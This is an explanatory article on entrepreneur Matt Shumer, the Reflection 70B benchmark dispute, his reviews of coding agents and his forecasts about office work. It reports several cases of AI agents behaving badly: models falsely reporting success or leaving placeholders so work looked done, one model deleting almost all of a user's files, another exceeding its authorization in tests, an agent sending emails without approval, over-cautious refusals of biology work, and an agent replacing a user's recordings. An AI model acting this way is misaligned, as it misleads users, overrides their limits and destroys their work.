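# Matt Shumer's posts on AI agents, the pace of progress and work

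## Who is Matt Shumer, and what was the Reflection 70B controversy?

Matt Shumer is an AI entrepreneur and investor who posts on the social network X about new AI models, the automation of office work, and coding agents, which are models that write, run, test and correct software over many steps with little human help. He co-founded OthersideAI, which makes the writing assistant HyperWrite. He reached his widest audience in February 2026 with the essay "Something Big Is Happening", which drew tens of millions of views. He had received less welcome attention in September 2024, when he announced a language model called Reflection 70B and outsiders could not reproduce the scores he published for it.

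### Career

Shumer and Jason Kuperberg founded OthersideAI in 2020 in Melville, on Long Island, according to VentureBeat's *Meet the new most powerful open source AI model in the world* (2024). Its product, HyperWrite, began as a browser extension that turned bullet points into emails. It grew to cover essays and summaries, and later browser tasks such as booking a flight or finding job candidates on LinkedIn, which makes it an early and simple AI agent. The company reported two million users in November 2023, but it was still small. The funding round it disclosed in March 2023 raised $2.8 million, far less than the large laboratories spend on their models.

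Shumer's own website, in a copy from February 2026, lists him as founder and chief executive of OthersideAI. The Harry Walker Agency's speaker page, *Matt Shumer*, calls him OthersideAI's former chief executive. He has evidently stepped down, but it is unclear exactly when. The job title on his website may already have been out of date, since the site presents work with GPT-5, a model from 2025, as his latest. The website also describes Shumer Capital, through which he invests in very young companies that make AI infrastructure, developer tools and products built around agents.

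In June 2026 Shumer joined Alpha School, a chain of private schools. Pupils there spend about two hours a day on learning apps set to each child's level, and the rest of the day on workshops and other programs, as Piper explains in *Why parents love a school with bogus numbers* (2026). The chain was growing fast that summer and planned campuses in 27 markets, according to Axios' *AI-powered Alpha Schools expands to 50 campuses* (2026). It is uncertain whether Shumer still works there in December 2026, because his profile from November can be read either way.

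### The launch of Reflection 70B

On September 5, 2024, Shumer announced Reflection 70B on X, calling it "the world's top open-source model." He presented it as a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion parameters. Meta lets anyone download the weights of its Llama models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so outside developers can train the models further on new examples. This is called fine-tuning, and it costs far less than training a model from scratch.

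Shumer's claims were very large for a fine-tune. He wrote that the model "beats GPT-4o on every benchmark tested", as Davison reports in *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices*. GPT-4o was then OpenAI's flagship model. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for scoring and comparing models. Shumer added that Reflection "clobbers" Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model almost six times its size, and said an even larger Reflection model would follow within a week.

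Shumer credited a method he called reflection-tuning, which trains a large language model (LLM) to notice and correct mistakes in its own reasoning. "LLMs hallucinate, but they can't course-correct," he told VentureBeat. The model was supposed to write a preliminary answer, check it for errors, and then give a corrected version. The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024) reproduced two of his examples. Asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", the model first counts two, then corrects this to three. Asked which planet is closest to the sun, it first answers Venus, then changes its answer to Mercury. Training on such examples was meant to teach the model to correct itself on other questions too. Special markers in the output separated the reasoning from the final answer, so that users could ignore the reasoning.

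Researchers already knew that models often do better when they write out intermediate steps, and others had used the name "reflection-tuning" before Shumer did. But *Reflections on Reflection*, from Air Street Press, noted that the gains earlier researchers had reported from such techniques were "not remotely comparable" to his.

The training examples came from Glaive, a startup that generates synthetic data, which is text written by one model to train others. Shumer had a stake in Glaive but did not mention it at the launch. Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, worked with him on the model. "We trained five iterations of the model over three weeks," Shumer told VentureBeat. He also said he had used a program to check the training data for test questions, since a model that has already seen the questions can score well without being more capable.

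Within a day, Reflection was the top trending model on Hugging Face, the site where developers share model weights. But Shumer's published claim of 99.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, looked wrong on its face. Some of the set's official answers are mistaken, as DailyAI pointed out in *Is Reflection 70B the most powerful open-source LLM or a scam?*, so a model that solved every problem correctly would lose marks on those. To score above 99%, it would have to give the same wrong answers as the answer key.

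### Five days of testing

On September 7, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis made the first serious check of Reflection by running the public weights on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Reflection scored the same as Llama 3 70B, the older generation, and "significantly lower" than Llama 3.1 70B, according to the firm's post in VentureBeat's *New open source AI leader Reflection 70B's performance questioned, accused of fraud* (2024). If Reflection was a fine-tune of Llama 3.1, the extra training had lowered its score. The firm also gave other models the standing instructions that were supposed to bring out Reflection's abilities, but the instructions made no difference.

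Shumer replied the same day, saying that the upload to Hugging Face had gone wrong. He said the files there mixed weights from several models, and that the version he had been using internally was better. People could test this explanation by running the right files once they were uploaded. New weights did go up, but they also fell well short. Shumer then said that the team had restarted training.

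Meanwhile, he gave a few testers access to a private interface, where they could send questions to a model on someone else's servers without seeing the model itself. Artificial Analysis reported on the evening of September 8 that this version showed "impressive performance but not to the level of the initial claims." The firm said it could not verify what it had tested, and asked why anyone would publish one version and demonstrate another, and why the better weights had not been released.

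A separate tester, Kristoph, tried a later version hosted by the cloud company Hyperbolic Labs, and a commenter copied the results into gileneo's *Report* (2024), a discussion thread on Hugging Face. Reflection scored about the same as Llama 3.1 70B across eight subjects of MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU, except in mathematics, where it was 3% ahead. These results were more favorable than the September 7 finding, but still far from what would be expected of a model that beats GPT-4o.

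By then, users had also found signs that the interface was sometimes passing their questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and returning Claude's answers as Reflection's. Some replies referred to Claude, while others left out the word "Claude" where it belonged, as if someone had set a filter to hide it. The interface also appeared to split text into tokens, the fragments a language model works with, as Claude does rather than as Llama does. Each family of models splits text differently, so testers can use this to help identify a model. Air Street Press wrote that as users caught on, the model behind the interface seemed to change several times, from Claude to two OpenAI models and then to a Llama model.

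One defender on Hugging Face downloaded the weights, ran them, and saw none of this behavior. Other users replied that this fit their allegation that the downloadable model was different from the one behind the interface. The defender's test was a fair test of the weights, but it could not rule out a different model behind the interface.

On the evening of September 8 an X user named Shin Megami Boson accused Shumer of "fraud in the AI research community." Shumer went quiet for almost two days, then apologized on September 10. "I got ahead of myself when I announced this project," he wrote, adding that a team was working to find out what had happened. Chaudhary also posted a statement, denying that he had ever run another company's model behind the interface but admitting that the scores he had given Shumer "haven't been reproducible so far." Neither of them explained why. Yuchen Jin of Hyperbolic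 Labs, who had spent a weekend trying to get the model to work, asked Shumer publicly why the private version did so much better. VentureBeat (2024) reported that Jin had heard nothing from him for more than 30 hours.

Two days after the apology, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. The AI researcher Lambert (2024) wrote in *Artifacts Log 4* that o1 "largely validated" Reflection's approach of having a model spend more computation on checking itself. This supports Shumer's hunch about where models were heading, but it doesn't show whether his own model could do what he said.

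### The post-mortems

Chaudhary published his account in early October, along with weights, training data, and training and testing code. He had found a bug in the benchmarking code that mishandled responses from an outside service during scoring, inflating the results on some tests, notably MATH and GSM8K. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post mortem report* (2024) gave the corrected scores beside the originals.

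| Benchmark | What it tests | Claimed at launch | Chaudhary's re-run | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 89.9% | 90.94% | +1.04 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 55.3% | 55.6% | +0.3 |
| HumanEval | Short programming problems | 91% | 89.02% | −1.98 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 79.7% | 70.8% | −8.9 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 99.2% | 95.22% | −3.98 |
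| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 90.13% | 87.63% | −2.5 |

Chaudhary said that he had reproduced all but two of the original scores. Jin objected that at least four had changed, and the table supports this unless "reproduced" is defined loosely. A bigger problem is that the corrected scores are still high. A model scoring 90.94% on MMLU would be far above the one that Artificial Analysis measured in September, and the bug does not explain that gap, because it raised Chaudhary's scores rather than lowering those that outsiders got. The corrected scores were also Glaive's own measurements. Hugging Face's public leaderboard later gave the re-released weights 59.35% on MMLU-Pro, according to Hugging Face's *Adding Evaluation Results*, but the launch figures did not include that test, so the result cannot be used to check them.

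Chaudhary acknowledged that he and Shumer should not have launched without testing, or "with the tall claims of having the best open-source model." He said they had not checked that other people could download and run the model. He repeated that he had never used Claude behind the interface or filtered words from its replies, though he could reproduce some of the odd behavior. He said the interface had run on Glaive's machines and that Shumer had no access to the code or the servers.

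Shumer gave his own post-mortem after trying to rebuild the model. Summiz's *Final Reflection 70B Update*, an automatic summary, outlines his account. Reflection began as a side project during a vacation. Early trials on an 8-billion-parameter Llama had mixed results, and a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power did little better on the 70-billion-parameter version. Shumer and Chaudhary then decided to retrain all of the model's weights. Chaudhary had computing power to spare and took over the training. From then on, Shumer had no direct access to the weights and relied on Chaudhary's reports and what he saw through the interface. He chose the launch date partly to get ahead of competitors, and he acknowledged that he had not properly checked the scores first.

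This account fits Chaudhary's, but it fits less well with what Shumer said at the time. He told a reporter that "we" had trained five versions, and he described the better model as his company's internal one. Readers in September 2024 would have thought he had the model himself.

Shumer then trained a new model from scratch with Chaudhary's data and scripts. It scored significantly lower than the launch figures, although Chaudhary had got results fairly close to them with the weights he released. Two training runs on the same data are never identical, but they should not differ by that much, and neither man explained the difference.

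It is established that the launch scores failed to reproduce. Artificial Analysis found this, Chaudhary conceded it within a week, and The Decoder reported in October that Shumer had conceded it too. Fraud, which requires intent to deceive, remains an allegation. Air Street Press said the affair looked like "genuine fraud" but labeled this as opinion. Bad scores alone would not support the charge, since careless testing can produce them, and Chaudhary did find a bug of that kind. The signs of Claude behind the interface do support it, because nobody relays another company's model by accident. If Chaudhary's description of the servers is right, Shumer could not have set up such a relay himself.

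The files released in October cannot show which model was answering questions in September. Only records from Glaive's servers could do that. One Reddit user pointed out that a month was long enough for Chaudhary to train a new model that would sometimes call itself Claude, which would make the earlier odd replies look innocent, but the user did not claim that he had done so.

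## How does Shumer test new models, and what does he say coding agents can do?

Shumer tests a new model by doing his ordinary work with it for a few days or weeks, then posts a verdict that covers the model's strengths and faults. AI companies often let him use a model before its public release. He had two weeks with GPT-5.2 for *My GPT-5.2 Review* (2025). Most of his work with the models is software, but he also has them write fiction, do research and plan meals.

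Some of what he notices this way, such as how closely someone has to watch a model, is hard to learn from a benchmark score. In *My Gemini 3 Review* (2025), he called the model's scores "insane" but set them aside to describe using it in Google's coding tool, Antigravity. Gemini would sometimes check a log briefly and report success while the program was still producing errors. It would also take a screenshot of a website, conclude that it looked good, and miss that the site wasn't running.

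He also checks whether a model understands what he left unsaid. He asked several models to plan a week of meals and told them he had no time to cook. Only GPT-5.2 Pro, a slower and more thorough version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, also kept the shopping list short.

Another advantage of private tasks like these is that nobody could have trained a model on Shumer's unreleased product ideas. Companies are under pressure to train on material that closely resembles public test questions, according to *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*.

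Shumer changes the tasks from one review to the next, rarely scores them, and is the only judge. When a new model does well, readers often can't tell whether the previous one would have done well too, because he did not give it the same task. He also knows which model he is using, and he has had years to get better at writing prompts.

Repeating the same task gives a fairer comparison. In *Fable 5.2 One-Shotted My Nephew's Dream Game*, Toumbourou (2026) described building a game from a child's drawings. The version he made by June 2026, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, wasn't worth playing for more than a couple of minutes. In November, Fable 5.2 turned the drawings into a game that was "a lot of fun". This is still only one user and one game.

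In *My GPT-5.2 Pro Deep Dive* (2025), Shumer wrote that he could see the improvement in code but was not qualified to say whether the new model answered medical questions better than the old one.

### Nine verdicts in fifteen months

| Date | Model | Company | Shumer's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | "serious, real, autonomous software engineering" |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 | Google | "without a doubt, my new daily driver" |
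| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | "the best model in the world" |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | "full autonomy" |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | The best "by far" |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | A large upgrade that he seldom felt in daily use |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | "completely shifted my allegiance overnight" (written in September) |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | "the daily driver I'd recommend to almost anyone" |
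| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | "the best model ever created" |

Most of these superlatives do not conflict, because each one compares a model with the others available at the time, and companies kept releasing better ones. Shumer also uses different models for different jobs. VentureBeat's *GPT-5.2 first impressions* quoted him calling GPT-5.2 Pro the best in the world, but that same month he found the standard GPT-5.2 too slow, used Claude Opus 4.5 for quick questions, and preferred Gemini 3 Pro for attractive interfaces.

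The best model may also be only slightly ahead. Shumer's impression, which he didn't base on any measurement, was that GPT-5.2 Pro was "probably 15% better" than the version before it, which was less than a month old. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, collected other people's scores in *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*. One widely used index, from Artificial Analysis, had GPT-5.2 tied with Gemini 3 Pro. That score was for the standard model, not Pro, so it doesn't refute Shumer.

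A few of his statements conflict. In September 2026 he recalled that OpenAI's models had been his "unquestioned default" for nearly a year, until Fable 5 came out in June. But in November 2025, during that period, he wrote that he had made Gemini 3 his daily driver. He had used it for only a few days by then, and a week later he was testing GPT-5.2, so his stated choice of daily model is weak evidence of what he will be using a month later.

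### GPT-5 and the one-hour prototype

Shumer got access to GPT-5 on July 21, 2025, and at first it disappointed him. After about a week of ordinary tasks, he thought it was only marginally better than Claude 4 Opus, the Anthropic model he had been using. He wrote that it felt "like GPT-4.2 at best."

One task changed Shumer's mind. He and HyperWrite's lead engineer spent an afternoon discussing a product with an elaborate interface and a system behind it for managing GPUs, the chips that run AI models. They expected a proof of concept to take weeks or months, and thought they would need at least a month to find out whether the product was worth building. That night Shumer gave GPT-5 a written specification, expecting it to run into problems immediately. An hour later he sent the engineer a working prototype.

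This is decent evidence that GPT-5 could build something substantial from a specification, but how much time it saved is less clear. The two men guessed at the figure of weeks or months, and nobody built the prototype by hand to check it. Some of the month they skipped was for customer research rather than programming. A prototype also leaves out much of what makes a finished product slow to build, such as handling errors and heavy use.

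Shumer used GPT-5 for a week of normal work without noticing how it differed from earlier models. He saw the difference only when he tried something he would not have asked of an earlier model. He then gave it other hard jobs. After three short rounds of prompting, it set up GPUs to start, scale and stop automatically. When it lacked current information on how to use a library for training language models, it looked up the documentation instead of making something up.

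He listed several faults in GPT-5. It sometimes ignored his instructions and made unrelated edits, unless he repeated the key instructions at the top of the prompt. It also stopped searching too early. When asked for a public figure's hometown, it found the city but needed several more prompts to find the specific town. He still preferred the older GPT-4.5 for difficult emails. GPT-5 also tended to end simple answers with offers of more help.

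### GPT-5.3-Codex and "full autonomy"

Shumer made his strongest claim about coding agents in *My GPT-5.3-Codex Review* (February 5, 2026), subtitled "Full Autonomy Has Arrived". He described stating the result he wanted, setting up tests, and leaving the computer for an hour or two. He was fairly confident that he would return to find the task done "near perfectly", however complex it was. Runs often took several hours, and a couple took more than eight. He wrote that the model did not get confused or give up partway.

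Shumer's main example was software that had to work on the public internet. He gave the agent access to Railway, a service that hosts programs. The agent would change the code, put the new version online, visit the live address, and read the server's logs for errors. If it found a problem, it revised the code and tried again. Shumer had seen other models do parts of this, but said this one completed the whole cycle almost every time.

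The loop works because each turn gives the agent an external check on its work, such as whether the page loads. Shumer gives the same reason for his main advice, which is to provide tests with a clear pass or fail before the agent starts. Without tests, an agent has to guess whether it has finished, and he had seen other models guess wrong. Claude Opus 4.5, he wrote, would sometimes patch around a problem or leave a placeholder so that the work looked done. He called GPT-5.3-Codex excellent without tests and "a different class of tool" with them.

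Tests cover only what someone thought to check, though, so an agent can pass them all and still leave a fault. Writing good tests also takes skill, and the person who writes them is still doing part of the engineering. Shumer's advice is good, but an agent that depends on a person's tests is autonomous in a narrower sense than "full autonomy" suggests.

Shumer's own working habits further narrow his claim about what coding agents can do. He criticized GPT-5 for needing "extremely detailed prompts", yet he said of his work with GPT-5.3-Codex, "I write extremely detailed prompts". These remarks are compatible because he had to explain to GPT-5 how to do the work, whereas with the newer model he mostly described the result. But he still put in a lot of effort before the agent began.

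The faults he listed were mostly about working with the model. He said it was slower than Opus 4.5, sometimes stopped reporting its progress mid-run, and wrote final summaries full of jargon. It was also weak at visual styling, made poor decisions when he asked it to design other agents, and broke some agents he cared about.

On the same day, the publisher and app maker Every published its own tests of the model. *GPT-5.3 Codex vs. Opus 4.6* (Shipper, 2026) compares it with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that day, while Shumer compared it with the older Opus 4.5. Every used several testers and four fixed tasks, which makes its results easier to interpret than his. Opus 4.6 scored 9.25 out of 10 and Codex 7.5. The hardest task was to build an online shop with 11 features. Opus built them all, but Codex left out the checkout.

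Every agreed with Shumer that Codex was reliable and could work alone for long periods. Codex redesigned an iPhone app with no build errors, while Opus produced many. But they disagreed about its judgment, which Shumer considered the most important improvement. He said that when a prompt was vague, Codex usually chose what he would have chosen. Shipper reported that it guessed or stalled on vague goals but did flawless work from detailed specifications. They probably disagreed because Every gave one high-level prompt per task and no further help, while Shumer's extremely detailed prompts left Codex less to guess. Every's result is the better guide for someone whose prompts aren't as detailed as Shumer's.

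### Several agents at once

Shumer also tested several copies of GPT-5.3-Codex as a multi-agent system, in which agents divide a task and exchange messages. He used software from AgentRelay and disclosed that he had recently invested in the company. He wrote that Opus agents had mostly seemed to talk for the sake of talking. The Codex agents split the job into separate parts without being told to, and he thought the work was faster and better. His review gave no example or measurement to support this impression.

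By April he thought the software around a model was often a bigger limitation than the model itself. In *My GPT-5.5 Review* (2026) he imagined one agent running a project "almost like a CEO managing a team", handing out work and comparing the results.

He had built something like this by September. *My GPT-6 Astra Review* (2026) describes what he calls the Manager Loop, in which one agent coordinates the project and keeps it moving while another writes the code in a separate session and calls on further agents as needed. He used it to build a simulated civilization and to make what he called substantial progress on a Grand Theft Auto-style game set in New York City. Both projects were much larger than the August 2025 prototype and used enormous amounts of computation. He warned that progress can level off unless someone sets up the coordination very carefully.

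### How the claims of autonomy aged

Shumer's later reviews help check his earlier ones. In August 2025 he called working with GPT-5 "serious, real, autonomous software engineering". He said it kept a clear understanding of big, messy codebases and "crushed" HyperWrite's, which was many years old. Six months later, he wrote that large codebases "still tripped it up", that it had made mistakes "relatively often", and that he "still had to drive to some extent".

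Shumer said he noticed more mistakes as he pushed the model harder, which is a reasonable explanation. The model had not become worse, and by then he also had a better one to compare it with. His August description was therefore too generous, and a few weeks of early access had not been enough to find the problems.

Shumer's later statements also cast doubt on "full autonomy". In April 2026 he said that GPT-5.5, a stronger model, was "not 100% there" and needed clear goals, strong constraints and real tests for important work. In September he wrote of an even stronger model, "I still wouldn't call long-running autonomy solved."

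When Shumer calls a model autonomous, it is safer to assume only that it needs less supervision than the last one. On that reading, his reviews hold up fairly well, since the jobs he hands over keep getting bigger. He also doesn't always oversell. In the review where he made Gemini 3 his daily driver, he warned about its false reports of success. He wrote of GPT-5.5 that "for 99% of use cases it won't matter", in a post collected by The AI Daily Brief. Allie K. Miller, another early tester in that roundup, said much the same.

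### Later models and other testers

Other reviewers liked GPT-5.4 in March 2026, but few would have said "by far". Mowshowitz wrote in *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade* that it put OpenAI "back in the game". He had thought Opus 4.6 better than OpenAI's earlier models for all but narrow uses, a very different view of GPT-5.3-Codex from Shumer's. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *GPT 5.4 is a big step for Codex* that he used GPT-5.4 for long, very specific to-do lists, because it did exactly what he asked, and Claude when he wanted more of an opinion. One of Every's testers, quoted in *GPT-5.4 OpenAI is back*, preferred GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.3-Codex mainly because its reasoning was easier to follow and correct.

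Fable 5 won Shumer over in June. Willison (2026) had no early access and spent about five and a half hours with it on release day. In *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5*, he writes that he found it slow and expensive but "something of a beast", and had trouble finding tasks it couldn't do.

Shumer then tried OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it deleted almost every file on his computer, including corporate documents. He came to trust its successor, GPT-6 Astra, much more. When a service he had built for friends went down, he typed "down, please fix" into his phone, and an hour later a friend told him it was working again.

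OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company gave Sol and Astra difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond what they were authorized to do. Sol, without the safeguards used in the released product, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. This fits Shumer's impression that Astra is more careful, though the test didn't measure how often either model deletes files.

Other sources also support his view that Fable 5.2 was the best model yet in November. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that it led the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 65, but took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), who also had early access, called it "almost" artificial general intelligence, by which he meant an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer.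 He added that it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, recommended the model for difficult, complex or long tasks. He expected most people to notice no appreciable gain over Claude Opus 5.5, which remained his default and which he thought was better at editing. His advice is compatible with Shumer's verdict, but it is more specific about when to use the model and so more useful to someone choosing one for everyday work.

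Shumer complained that Fable 5.2 was too cautious, and he also reported that an agent had sent emails without approval. Turner (2026), in *Do something interesting with Fable 5.2*, ran into a form of the model's caution too, warning that anyone doing real biology work would probably hit its safety restrictions. The emails are the more serious complaint, because the kind of tests Shumer recommends would not necessarily have caught them. Such tests can confirm that an agent finished a job, but someone also has to specify what the agent may not do along the way.

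## What does Shumer predict for office work, and how have the predictions held up?

Shumer's most widely read prediction is that AI will soon do to other office work what it has already done to programming. He made it in "Something Big Is Happening", which he published on his website on February 9, 2026, and then shared on X. SeanZoR's paraphrase of the essay, *Something Big Is Happening* (2026), reports that X counted 39.7 million views by February 10. *Something Big Is Happening — But Not What You Think* (Losey, 2026) puts the total above 80 million within days. X's counts are not always reliable, but very few essays about AI have had an audience that large.

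### The argument

Shumer begins with February 2020, when few people were worried about a virus that would change their lives within about three weeks. He thinks AI has reached the same point and that most people will again notice too late.

Shumer's main evidence is his own job. In *Something big is happening in AI — and most people will be blindsided* (2026), the shortened version that Fortune ran on February 11, he writes, "I am no longer needed for the actual technical work of my job." He says he describes the app he wants in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours, and comes back to finished software. The AI writes tens of thousands of lines of code, opens the app, clicks through it, and fixes what doesn't work before telling him it is ready.

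Shumer thinks programmers are the first to go through this. He says the AI companies concentrated on code early "because building AI requires a lot of code", in a passage mickmel quotes in *AI is improving itself*. He expects law, finance, medicine, accounting and customer service to follow. Earlier machines replaced particular skills, so displaced workers could retrain, but he calls AI "a general substitute for cognitive work" that will also be improving at whatever job they retrain for. He concludes that no job done on a computer is safe "in the medium term."

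Shumer advises readers to pay $20 a month for Claude or ChatGPT, choose the strongest model, and spend an hour a day trying it on real work. He also advises them to build up savings, be careful about new debt, and lean toward work that depends on trust, physical presence or a professional license. Most of this is inexpensive and would be reasonable even if he were wrong about the timing. But he doesn't explain how to check the results, although his own reviews describe models that reported success when their work had failed. For example, he suggests that a lawyer ask for every clause in a contract that could hurt the client, but the lawyer can't tell from the answer alone whether the model missed one.

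### METR's time horizons

Fortune cut the passages on METR's measurements and on AI helping to build AI, which contain much of the essay's evidence beyond Shumer's experience.

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task a model can handle. It works out how long each task takes a skilled person, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, as METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The curve can be written as

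p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how sharply the chance falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is h, because when t equals h the chance is exactly 50%. A five-hour horizon therefore means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person five hours. The model itself may finish much sooner.

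Shumer wrote that the length of tasks AI models could complete grew from ten minutes to nearly five hours in about a year, with Claude Opus 4.5 reaching the higher figure in November 2025. He said this length was doubling roughly every seven months, perhaps speeding up to every four. From this he forecast that AI would work independently for days within a year, for weeks within two years, and on month-long projects within three.

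The table compares the forecast with those doubling times. It starts from five hours in late November 2025 and assumes eight-hour days and 40-hour weeks.

| Date | Horizon if it doubles every seven months | Horizon if it doubles every four months | Shumer's forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2027 | 21 hours (under 3 working days) | 62 hours (about 8 working days) | Days |
| February 2028 | 69 hours (almost 2 working weeks) | 490 hours (about 12 working weeks) | Weeks |
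| February 2029 | 226 hours (almost 6 working weeks) | 3,900 hours (about 2 working years) | Month-long projects |

His forecast follows the slower trend, so it is more cautious than the rest of the essay.

The next measurement was well above that trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported that METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In January she had predicted about 24 hours for the best model at the end of 2026, but by early March she thought her forecasts were far too conservative. METR's 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, though, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 could already do most of METR's tasks.

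METR responded on November 20 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than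 tasks that take two. The early gains Shumer describes were therefore easier than they look, and the later rise to five hours was more impressive.

The effect of long horizons on a workplace is less clear. METR's chart covers programming and AI research, and does not measure how many jobs AI could displace, as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) pointed out. METR (2026) noted in January that all its tasks were self-contained, whereas most months-long human work requires collaboration. Shumer's forecast of month-long projects could come true on METR's scale even if a model still could not replace an employee for a month.

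### AI building AI

Shumer also quotes the statement in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) that the model was "instrumental in creating itself". OpenAI's team had used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. Other software companies were already using AI for similar tasks, and Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) said that headlines claiming Codex had built itself were an overstatement. Shumer went further, writing that the people building AI believe an "intelligence explosion" has begun, in which each generation of AI builds a smarter one more quickly.

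Since then the evidence has become more favorable to his predictions. METR investigated Anthropic in the fall and concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to three times. AI's research work probably accounted for most of the gain, according to Mowshowitz's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

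Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). An intelligence explosion would require the speed-up to keep growing, and a single estimate at one company can't establish that.

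### From code to other office work

Shumer's GPT-5.3-Codex review contains a good reason to doubt that other office work will follow programming so closely. He wrote that the agent did best when it had tests to pass. Most memos, strategies and letters to clients have no equivalent test.

The same difference affects how companies train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in code and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. According to Newsroom America, it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. METR's November update included some tasks of this kind. Models were asked to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are closer to research than to ordinary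 office work, but they require judgment that no automatic test can replace.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, gives a smaller example in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*. The journalist Kelsey Piper was building an app with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when the agent deleted her carefully chosen recordings of English sounds and replaced them with AI-generated ones that were all subtly wrong. A test that checked whether the files existed and played would have passed, so someone had to listen to them to catch the errors.

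The essay and the review also give different impressions of how much work Shumer did himself. In the review he says he wrote "extremely detailed prompts", while in the essay he makes a few plain requests, leaves the design to the AI, and finds the result "usually perfect".

One possible explanation is that he was also using Opus 4.6. He credits both models in the essay, and Every's testers had found Opus much better than Codex at working from a short, high-level prompt. But Opus 4.6 had been public for only four days when he published the essay. "Usually perfect" also doesn't quite fit his statement, a few lines earlier, that the work needs "no corrections", because someone still has to find the exceptions.

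There is still a reasonable case that progress in code will carry over to other office work. Much office work already happens in software, so an agent that can program can also clean a spreadsheet, reconcile two sets of accounts, or search a folder of contracts. Some of this work can be checked, since totals must balance and cited cases must exist. OpenAI presented GPT-5.3-Codex as a tool for all kinds of professional work on a computer. Mollick's high opinion of Fable 5.2 in November also covered intellectual work on a computer in general.

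An AI can also change a job without doing all of it. The managing partner of a large law firm told Shumer that using AI was like having a team of associates available instantly. If so, the firm might hire fewer associates even though a partner still reads everything. Shumer's most careful wording is that AI is coming for "significant parts" of any job done on a screen, which is much easier to defend than the suggestion that other workers will soon be able to walk away for four hours as he does.

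### Objections and replies

Marcus objected that Shumer gave no data on how often the new systems build a complex app without errors, and didn't tell readers that METR's headline figure is based on a 50% success rate. Both points are fair. That rate is useful to a programmer who can run the tests and try again, but far less useful to an accountant filing a tax return. Marcus also cited a different METR study, in which programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. This is a problem for Shumer's argument, which depends heavily on his own impressions. Marcus conceded that something had changed, and that people could let the latest systems work unsupervised more than before.

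In *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, Pedro Pavón attacked the comparison of AI with Covid. He wrote that the virus spread without anyone's permission, while AI has to get through markets, regulation, purchasing departments and liability rules. In *Fact checking AI claims*, Weeks gave the example of Morgan Stanley, which began piloting an AI assistant for its financial advisors in 2021 and finished rolling it out in 2023.

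Shumer had allowed for some of this. He wrote that the effects would take "some time to ripple through the economy", and listed regulation, liability and institutional inertia among the things that give workers more time. But these allowances make his comparison with Covid harder to defend, because in describing February 2020 he stressed that the whole world changed in three weeks.

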